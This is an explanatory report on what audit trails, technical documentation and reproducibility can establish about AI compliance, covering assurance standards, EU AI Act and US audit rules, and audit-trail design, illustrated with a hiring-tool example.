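# Auditability Requirements for AI Systems: What Audit Trails, Documentation and Reproducibility Can Establish About Compliance

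## What does it mean to audit an AI system?

In an audit, someone uses evidence to check a claim against fixed criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long audited company accounts this way, and policymakers, investors and insurers now want something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). A developer may claim that people supervise its system, that the system rarely makes mistakes or that it obeys the law. Outsiders can seldom confirm such claims just by using the product, so laws and standards increasingly require the companies that build and use AI to keep logs of what their systems do, write technical documentation and admit outside auditors.

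Those records are much better evidence for some claims than for others. Suppose a company buys a tool that reads job applications and scores each one from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores under 40 gets a rejection letter, but company policy requires a recruiter to review each rejection before the letter goes out. A log entry can show whether the tool scored a particular applicant on a particular day, but log entries alone can't establish the broader claim that the company obeyed the law all year.

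### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

The most careful account of what an audit needs comes from accountancy, in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers checks on anything other than past financial accounts, for example on a greenhouse gas statement or on a firm's compliance with a law. Accountants call such a check an assurance engagement. It involves at least three parties: the party responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who does the checking, and the users who rely on the report. The practitioner cannot be either of the other two.

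Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must establish that certain preconditions hold. The subject must be identifiable and consistently measurable. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The practitioner must expect to obtain the evidence, the conclusion must go into a written report, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. If a precondition fails and the client cannot fix it, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless a law requires it, and even then may not present the work as an ISAE 3000 engagement.

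The claim "Our hiring tool is fair" fails on the criteria, because the IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations. A checkable version would be: "Between 1 January and 30 June, a recruiter reviewed every rejection before the applicant received it, as version 3 of our hiring policy requires." *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts the preconditions to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending email on their own. It requires slightly more than the accountants do. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim has to name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a test that the evidence happens to pass.

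Their possible verdicts on such a claim are supported, contradicted and undecidable. Accountants use a close equivalent of "undecidable", the disclaimer of conclusion, when they cannot get enough evidence to form a view. So if the company has lost its review records for May, the auditor should count May as neither a pass nor a breach.

### How sure the auditor has to be

Auditors rarely check everything, so any conclusion might be wrong. The IAASB calls this engagement risk, the chance that an auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion on information that contains a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to people who use the information. The risk depends on how prone the subject is to error, whether the company's own controls would catch an error, and how likely the audit tests are to miss it. The auditor directly influences only the last of these.

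In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for instance that the company complied with its policy in all material respects. A limited assurance engagement leaves more risk, so the auditor says only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company did not comply. For the hiring tool, limited assurance might rest on interviews with recruiters and monthly totals of reviewed rejections. Reasonable assurance would probably mean drawing a sample of rejections and tracing each one to an actual review. Someone who hears only that the company "passed an audit" cannot tell which kind of engagement it was.

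Reasonable assurance is well short of certainty. Auditors work from samples and use judgement, and the IAASB expects most evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive. It also says that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Under its rules, an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) repeats the definitions of both levels unchanged.

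Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a different scale for the developers of the most capable AI systems. Their four AI Assurance Levels depend on how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company the audit covers. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. If they are right, no audit of a leading AI company in early 2026 could have ruled out such deception.

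### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

A model evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and reports how it did. It doesn't require a prior claim or a pass mark, though an auditor can use the result as evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluations alone cannot settle every claim about safety, because risk also comes from computing hardware, governance and systems that a company uses only internally. They call judging the whole from one part an abstraction error. Even a thorough evaluation of the hiring tool's scoring model would not reveal that recruiters approve rejections without reading them.

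The IAASB also distinguishes assurance from "agreed-upon procedures", in which a contractor runs tests the client has agreed to and reports the factual findings without a conclusion. Some work called AI auditing may be closer to agreed-upon procedures.

Certification ends with a certificate confirming that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit often comes first, but most people who rely on the certificate never read the audit report. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess whether certain high-risk AI systems conform to the law, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe in *Can AI be Auditable?* In a regulatory inspection, by contrast, the inspector acts for the state and can usually compel the company to hand over records, and the inspection may lead to orders or fines.

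People use the term "audit" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) counts a study of facial analysis systems as an external audit. That study found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In studies like this, researchers start from their own measurements rather than a company's statement. The nearest equivalent in ISAE 3000 is a direct engagement, in which the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria instead of checking someone else's measurement.

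### What makes a system auditable

Verma and colleagues define an AI system as auditable if the system and the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining it can be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. They distinguish auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, making its decisions understandable to people. A system can be auditable without much of either. For example, an auditor may be able to establish that a recruiter reviewed every rejection, even if the auditor doesn't know why the model gave each applicant their score.

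Guidance on AI agents tends to define auditability more narrowly, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards. Statement 4 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI falls somewhere between the broader and narrower definitions, with "the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes" across a system's life.

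These definitions can give opposite answers about the same system. An agent with a perfect log but no policy to judge it by is auditable in the narrow sense, yet nobody can say whether it complied. A hiring tool with clear standards and extensive documentation might satisfy much of Verma and colleagues' definition and still leave no usable record of what it did on a given day. It seems better to tie auditability to particular claims, as Zhao and colleagues do, so that the same tool can be auditable for one claim but not another. A system or claim is then auditable when outsiders can check it against stated criteria, using evidence they can obtain.

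### From company accounts to AI

Financial auditors have had to adapt to automation before. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies moved their books onto computers in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s the Equity Funding scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly.

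Raji and colleagues wanted AI companies to borrow from this tradition, and from the aerospace and medical device industries. In their framework, SMACTR, a team of employees checks a product against the company's declared principles before launch, and each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. They chose insiders because employees can look at the training data and intermediate versions of the model, while an outside auditor can often see only the model's outputs. However, employees are less independent than outside auditors. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results externally.

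Raji and colleagues also held that an audit earns trust by following an established process. The accounting scholar Michael Power had earlier seen a danger in this. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes how auditing spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Power's worry is that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and everyone takes comfort from the audit while the activity itself goes largely unexamined. This could easily happen with the hiring tool. If the company adds a "reviewed" button and recruiters click it after two seconds, the log will look perfect even though little reviewing took place.

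Power's argument suggests asking of any audit record whether it would look different if the activity behind it had been empty. The argument does not show how often audits fail in this way, and it is no reason to give up on them.

### Five kinds of claim

Claims about an AI system fall roughly into five kinds. For the hiring tool they might run as follows.

1. An event happened: on 3 March the tool gave application 4471 a score of 38.
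2. A given configuration was in force: throughout March the company ran version 2.3 of the tool with a cut-off of 40.
3. People followed a process: a recruiter reviewed every rejection in March before the letter went out.
4. The system performs to a stated level: the tool passes at least nine in ten of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would shortlist, women and men alike.
5. The organisation complied with the law: the company met its legal duties in using the tool during the year.

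The IAASB similarly sorts the subjects of assurance into performance, physical or system condition, the design and operation of processes, and behaviour such as legal compliance. One of its examples of a process is a firm's procedures for hiring and training staff. It warns that its categories overlap, and the categories used here overlap too.

An event claim needs the least evidence. One authentic record can be enough, though a second record kept by someone else strengthens the evidence. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each separately record a single email, and the three records are consistent.

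The log entry for application 4471 gives only limited support for a configuration claim. If the entry includes the version number, it is evidence that version 2.3 ran at that moment. A claim about the whole of March also needs a record of every change to the model, the cut-off and the surrounding software. However, a configuration record cannot replace event records. Zhao and colleagues give the case of an agent whose settings include an approval step. The settings are evidence of what the agent could do, but they are not enough to determine whether anyone approved the emails it sent in March.

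A process claim such as "a recruiter reviews every rejection before the letter goes out" is hard to verify because it covers every case. One authentic record of a letter sent without a review contradicts the claim, but even ten thousand records of proper reviews do not support it unless the auditor also knows that no rejection is missing from the log. This completeness is separate from integrity, which means only that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. To test completeness, the auditor needs a record that the company does not control, such as an outside mail carrier's count of letters. Even a complete log does not show what a recruiter understood when clicking "reviewed". *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on decision records, distinguishes whether a record matches what happened (fidelity) from whether what happened met the rule (conformance), and argues for stating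 explicitly what a record does not establish.

A performance claim calls for a different sort of evidence altogether. The company may have followed its process to the letter with a tool that scores people badly, and only a measurement can find that out. Suppose the vendor tests the tool on old applications and reports that it passes 91 per cent of the people whom recruiters shortlisted. Four terms from machine learning help in judging that figure:

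- Computational reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same data, code and settings. A second analyst reruns the vendor's test and also gets 91 per cent. (The Australian standard is looser and asks for "similar model performance with the same dataset".)
- Replication means reaching the same finding with new data or an independently built method, such as a test on this year's applicants.
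- Leakage means that information reaches a model or its developers that would be unavailable in real use, so that the test score is too good. The old applications might still contain the recruiters' notes from the interviews.
- Validity is whether the measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

Rerunning the test does not address leakage or poor validity, because a flawed test will give the same 91 per cent every time. Validity is the harder problem here. The test uses recruiters' past choices as a stand-in for who would do the job well, so if those recruiters favoured graduates of a few universities, a tool that copies them will score highly. Zhao and colleagues cite draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST that makes the same criticism, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". They add that even a sound evaluation does not establish that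 its result will hold in a new deployment.

Someone judging legal compliance can use all of this evidence but must also decide what the law requires, including which duties fall on the company rather than the vendor and how much human review is enough. Zhao and colleagues leave such questions out of their verdicts and treat legal compliance as a separate judgement. Accountants can go further under ISAE 3000, which lets an auditor presume that criteria in a law are suitable, absent signs to the contrary, and give an opinion that a company complied with that law in all material respects. That opinion does not bind a court, and it is more useful for some duties than for others. Two auditors will probably agree on whether a company kept its logs for a fixed period, but they may well disagree on whether it provided "appropriate" oversight. When they do, the criterion starts to fail the IAASB's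 own requirement that criteria be reliable.

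## What records and outside audits does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the most detailed legal duties to keep records about AI. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued non-binding ethics guidelines. US law is less detailed on records but has one or two instructive rules on outside audits.

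The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and the marking of exams. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices and toys, and an AI system in such a product can be high-risk if it has a safety function. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the hiring tool from the previous section falls under Annex III. Its vendor is the provider, and the company that screens applicants with it is the deployer.

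The main duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original dates, shown in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the lateness of technical standards and of the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover the articles on conformity assessment and post-market monitoring, which are in other parts of the Act, but these have little effect until the classification rules apply.

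Older systems get a further exemption. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of version 2.3 in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2029, an auditor may therefore find a private employer using a high-risk hiring tool that has no legally required log.

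The table lists the EU duties. Member states designate the notified bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems.

| Duty | What must exist | Who writes it | Who may read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | A file on design, data, testing and risks | Provider | Authorities, and the notified body if there is one | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
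| Provider's logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic records of events | The system, as the provider designed it | Provider, and authorities on a reasoned request | At least 6 months |
| Deployer's logs (Article 26) | The same kind of records, where the deployer controls them | The system; the deployer stores them | Deployer, and authorities in an investigation | At least 6 months |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | A declaration of conformity, sometimes with a certificate | Provider; a notified body issues any certificate | Authorities | 10 years |
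| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | A plan, and data on performance in use | Provider, partly from deployers' data | Authorities | 10 years for the plan; no set period for the data |
| General-purpose models (Article 53) | A model file, information for customers and a public summary of training content | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities; customers; the public | No general period in Article 53 |

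### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this for themselves.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file. For the hiring tool, the vendor would have to state the version and its relation to earlier versions, the general logic of the scoring, and what the model is designed to optimise. The file would also cover where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, the means of human oversight, the risk management system, and the changes the vendor makes over the tool's lifetime. The vendor has to explain how it measures accuracy and possible discrimination, and include test logs and test reports dated and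 signed by the person responsible. A signed report helps an auditor because it identifies someone who can answer questions about the performance figures.

Most of this is relevant to claims about how the system is configured and how it performs. The file can show that the vendor built a screen for recruiters to review the system's output, but it would not normally contain the recruiters' reviews, because those happen later and at another company.

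Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. Since the Omnibus, "small mid-caps", the next size up, may use it too. The Commission must supply the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The form must still cover the elements in Annex IV, so firms can simplify only the detail and presentation.

The file is harder to write when several companies contributed to the system. If an employer repurposes a general text-analysis product to screen job applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, and it must write the file. The original vendor must then hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption protects vendors from having to support uses they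 never agreed to, but it could also leave the new provider having to document a system whose workings it can't examine. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will give, with an exception for some free and open-source components.

### What the system must log

Article 12 is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, part of a website that reproduces the Act. The logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

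- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider's monitoring after launch
- letting deployers monitor the system in operation.

For most systems, the article does not list the fields a log must contain, so the vendor of the hiring tool must work out for itself whether a score, a change to the cut-off or a recruiter's click is a relevant event.

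The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item relates to Article 14, which generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

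An auditor could use these fields to check whether two named people handled each match and to examine the images behind suspected false matches. However, the legal minimum covers only inputs that produced a match, so an auditor could not use it to estimate how often the system missed someone on the watchlist. It also leaves out what the two people decided, so a log could comply without showing whether they accepted or rejected a match.

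### Six months of logs, ten years of documents

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). The same rule covers the provider's quality management documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity.

The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Financial institutions keep them as part of their existing regulatory records. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Data-protection law can require earlier deletion, which is one reason the Act does not require everyone to keep everything.

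Both duties cover only the logs that each company controls. If the vendor runs the hiring tool on its own servers, it probably holds most of the logs and the employer holds few or none. If the employer runs the tool itself, the reverse is true. The Act does not require both to keep a record of the same event, so there may be no second log to check the first against.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short to check claims about a full year. An auditor who arrives in January to check whether recruiters reviewed every rejection during the previous year could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the records from January to June. The employer could keep them longer, and an "appropriate" period for a hiring tool should arguably cover at least the time in which a rejected applicant can sue, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the company. The minimum is also only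 a tenth of the five years the AI Office has to impose a penalty after an infringement, so logs that might prove the infringement could be deleted well before that period ends.

### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, carry out this assessment without any outside party.

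Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after launch are consistent with that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Because no independent practitioner is involved, this is not an assurance engagement.

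Biometric systems are the main exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which are the Commission's own substitute. If the relevant standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must do the assessment. In some cases, such as biometric systems for police use, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of system that notified bodies can assess, and in Annex III only biometric systems have a code.

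For Annex I products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law that already applies. If a medical device already needs an outside assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

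Under Annex VII, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can issue a certificate only if the AI system conforms to the requirements. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of verification have failed. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the notified body periodically audits the quality management system while a certificate is valid.

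The Act provides for outside audits of only a minority of systems, and these audits mainly examine the provider. Neither procedure covers what the employer's recruiters do each day. A certificate would be good evidence that the provider's system met the requirements when the notified body assessed it, but very weak evidence that a particular employer used it properly in March.

EU law is more explicit about audit opinions in the Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor must give an opinion on compliance that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot examine something must explain why. For AI systems built into such platforms, the European Union treats these audits and the platforms' risk assessments as the starting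 point for an assessment under the AI Act, but no similar audit requirement applies to the hiring tool.

### After the system is on sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, to evaluate whether the systems still comply. Some of the data will come from deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell the provider when something looks wrong.

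The provider's plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. An earlier version of the article required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The Omnibus replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is reasonable, since a maker of surgical robots and a vendor of hiring software are unlikely to collect the same data, but it may make providers' plans harder for auditors to compare.

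Monitoring could help check the performance claim from the previous section. If the employer sent back its recruiters' own decisions on a sample of applicants, the vendor could see whether the tool still passes nine in ten of the applicants the recruiters would shortlist. The Act does not require that test, though, and an auditor would learn much less from a monitoring plan based on customer complaints and server errors.

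### Who can demand the records

Few of these records are public. Providers must give the authorities the technical documentation on a reasoned request, and access to any logs the providers control. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, get full access to documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and necessary for their task. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

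A rejected applicant has no right under these articles to inspect the log. But Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An equality body that suspects discrimination now requests information from the market surveillance authority, which must pass it on without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain it from the vendor or employer. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

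The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large platforms. Exceptions include some police and financial systems. If the maker of a large language model sold a hiring tool built on it, the AI Office would supervise the maker, while an unrelated employer using the tool would still answer to a national authority. Someone investigating one applicant's rejection might then have to go to both regulators to see the whole sequence of events.

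During an inspection, AI Office staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms or files. They can also order a company to explain its system and to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance. A retention order could save logs that the company might otherwise delete after six months, but only if the AI Office issues it in time. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties on one that refuses an inspection.

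The AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors to assist it. The regulation does not specify what these auditors must conclude or at what level of assurance. They work for the regulator, so their findings are evidence for an official decision and need not be an opinion that investors or customers could rely on.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

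Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to produce three sets of documents. The first is a technical file that the AI Office and national authorities can request. Under Annex XI, it must describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The second set describes the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build products on it. The third is a public summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two sets unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

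Article 53 sets no general retention period. Providers outside the EU usually have to appoint an EU representative, who must keep a copy of the technical file for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and must describe the methods and results in their technical file. The Commission may run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts to carry them out. But the Act doesn't require an annual outside audit of the provider, so in most years the provider's own conclusion about a model's compliance may be the only one.

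### The draft logging standards

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to write standards that fill in much of the detail. Its *General FAQ* page lists record keeping through logging among the subjects. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers, according to the Joint Research Centre's brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Authorities can still rebut the presumption, but it puts the provider in a much stronger position.

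Two draft standards cover AI system logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which builds on it. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international draft supplies the technical specification and the European draft ties it to the requirements of the AI Act.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrotechnical association, summarises the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that was then out for a vote. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight (interventions by users or operators) all trigger logging. The log has to record errors and how the system handled them, including retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. It also includes times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete logs. An annex offers a sample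 data structure, but the draft imposes no fixed format, so two systems could both follow the standard and produce logs that an auditor can't easily compare.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts events by the purposes in Article 12, with separate clauses on events that help analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring by providers and by deployers. It requires companies to keep reassessing which events they log, and covers log storage and protection and the extra fields for remote biometric identification. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It will affect employers who use those systems mostly through what vendors choose to build.

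On the available record, both standards are still drafts. Voting on the earlier draft of the international standard ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached the final draft stage, while the European one had only just gone out for public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry step is dated 28 May 2026 in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) entry. Comments could still change the European text considerably.

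Standards for quality management are further along. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) announced the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that providers need, and the EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Providers can therefore already build their management procedures to a recognised European standard, but they cannot yet do the same for the logs that would help show whether those procedures work.

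### Outside audits in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and its rules on AI audits differ most in what they require an auditor to conclude. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, is closest to the example used here. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic category, then divides each group's rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

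The law sets no pass mark for that ratio, and the auditor does not have to conclude that the tool is fair, accurate or lawful. This "audit" is therefore close to what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The requirement is narrow, but the arithmetic is clear, so two auditors with the same data should get the same answer.

State laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive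 material from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

That law does not require an audit of compliance. A developer can satisfy the disclosure rule by truthfully stating that outside evaluators played little part. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

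An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. From 2026, it would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report would have had to assess in detail the developer's steps to comply, identify any non-compliance and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor would have had to sign it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but it remains a useful drafting example because it specified the claim under audit and the report's contents as well as the due date.

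Illinois also has a frontier-model law. In September 2026 California added laws on independent verifiers and on a registry of auditors, and in December 2026 AI companies committed to hiring outside auditors. The California laws and the companies' commitment deal primarily with who does the checking. A registry can help customers check an auditor's qualifications and conflicts of interest, but registration alone does not determine what the auditor must examine. What the companies' audits can establish depends largely on whether the engagement terms call for reasonable assurance about a whole safety policy or only for a few agreed tests on one model.

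Bills in Congress have proposed both voluntary audit guidelines and mandatory government testing. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have the standards institute NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance of AI systems. The guidelines would give auditors common methods, but no company would have to hire an auditor. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would instead require developers of advanced systems to submit to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment. The government would evaluate the systems itself, and no private auditor would issue an opinion.

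### Which record settles which claim?

The AI Act is much more specific about requiring logs than about how to use them as evidence. Article 12 links logging to broad purposes such as monitoring, but it does not specify which records could be used to check which claims.

The hiring tool's vendor could log every score, error and software update and have a good argument that it meets Article 12. But if recruiters record their reviews in the employer's separate personnel software, checking the claim that "a recruiter reviewed every rejection before the letter went out" requires at least three sets of records: scores from the tool, reviews from the personnel software and letters from the mail system. Only the scores clearly come from the high-risk AI system. Someone also has to make sure that all three sets use the same application number, or nobody will be able to match them.

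The draft standards would narrow this gap somewhat. ISO/IEC 24970 treats human oversight as an event to log, so the log should show when a recruiter overrides a score. It is less clear whether a recruiter who accepts a rejection has "intervened", and the employer's policy is mostly about those cases.

Leaving the details to standards still has good reasons behind it. The relevant events in a hiring tool have little in common with those in a surgical robot, so a list in the Act would either be very long or fit most systems badly. Engineers will also find new failure modes, and a standards committee can revise a technical document without amending the Act. The European Commission adds that harmonised standards give providers legal certainty. A small vendor would probably rather follow a published specification than guess which events a regulator will consider relevant.

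This approach has already caused delays in the EU, where late standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also lets committees make choices with legal weight in a process that outsiders find hard to follow. For example, if a committee leaves an event out of the logging standard, a vendor may still benefit from the presumption of conformity when an auditor complains that the event is missing. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

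Standards seem like the right place for the list of events, but an auditor also needs a statement of which claims each record can support and who else should hold a matching record. A standard could include that statement without setting a single log format for every industry. Until one does, the auditor and the company have to agree on these points themselves, preferably before the six months run out.

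## How is a tamper-evident audit trail built?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's events and decisions that lets someone reconstruct what happened. It is tamper-evident if later changes leave detectable signs, which is a weaker property than being tamper-proof. Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography cannot stop someone from deleting log entries and can only reveal the deletion afterwards. Preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require logs to be tamper-proof or even tamper-evident.

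*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that combines technical logs with records of human decisions, because the facts an investigator needs when something goes wrong are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. In this design, a capture layer produces events, a store layer preserves them, and auditors read them through a use layer.

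### Capturing events and decisions

Most events come from "emitters", small pieces of software that engineers attach to the tools they already use. When a training run starts, a test finishes or a new version goes live, the emitter writes an event in a fixed format. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to demonstrate this. An engineer adds a few lines to a training script, and the library logs the settings and results of each run.

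Software can't capture a manager's reasons for allowing a launch, so people record such decisions themselves, on a form that writes to the same trail. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model. A waiver permits an exception to the normal controls for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement of fact, for example that testing is complete. The form has fields for the person responsible, their reasons, what the decision covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. If the employer let version 2.3 of the hiring tool run until 30 April without its annual bias test, the trail should contain a waiver.

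The table gives the main records that Ojewale and colleagues want at each stage.

| Stage | Technical records | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and training of the base model | Data sources, collection methods and licences; filtering; dataset versions; training settings; test results | Approval to start training; waivers for particular data sources; decision to release |
| Choice of a base model | Name, version and supplier; licence limits; the supplier's documentation | Intended and excluded uses; who owns the project |
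| Adaptation and testing | Fine-tuning data; human feedback; versions of prompts, tools and safety rules; test results and their scope | Approval of the data; decision that the system is ready, with any conditions |
| Deployment | Which version went live, where and when; settings that affect its behaviour | Decision to go live; which users may have it; who may change it or roll it back |
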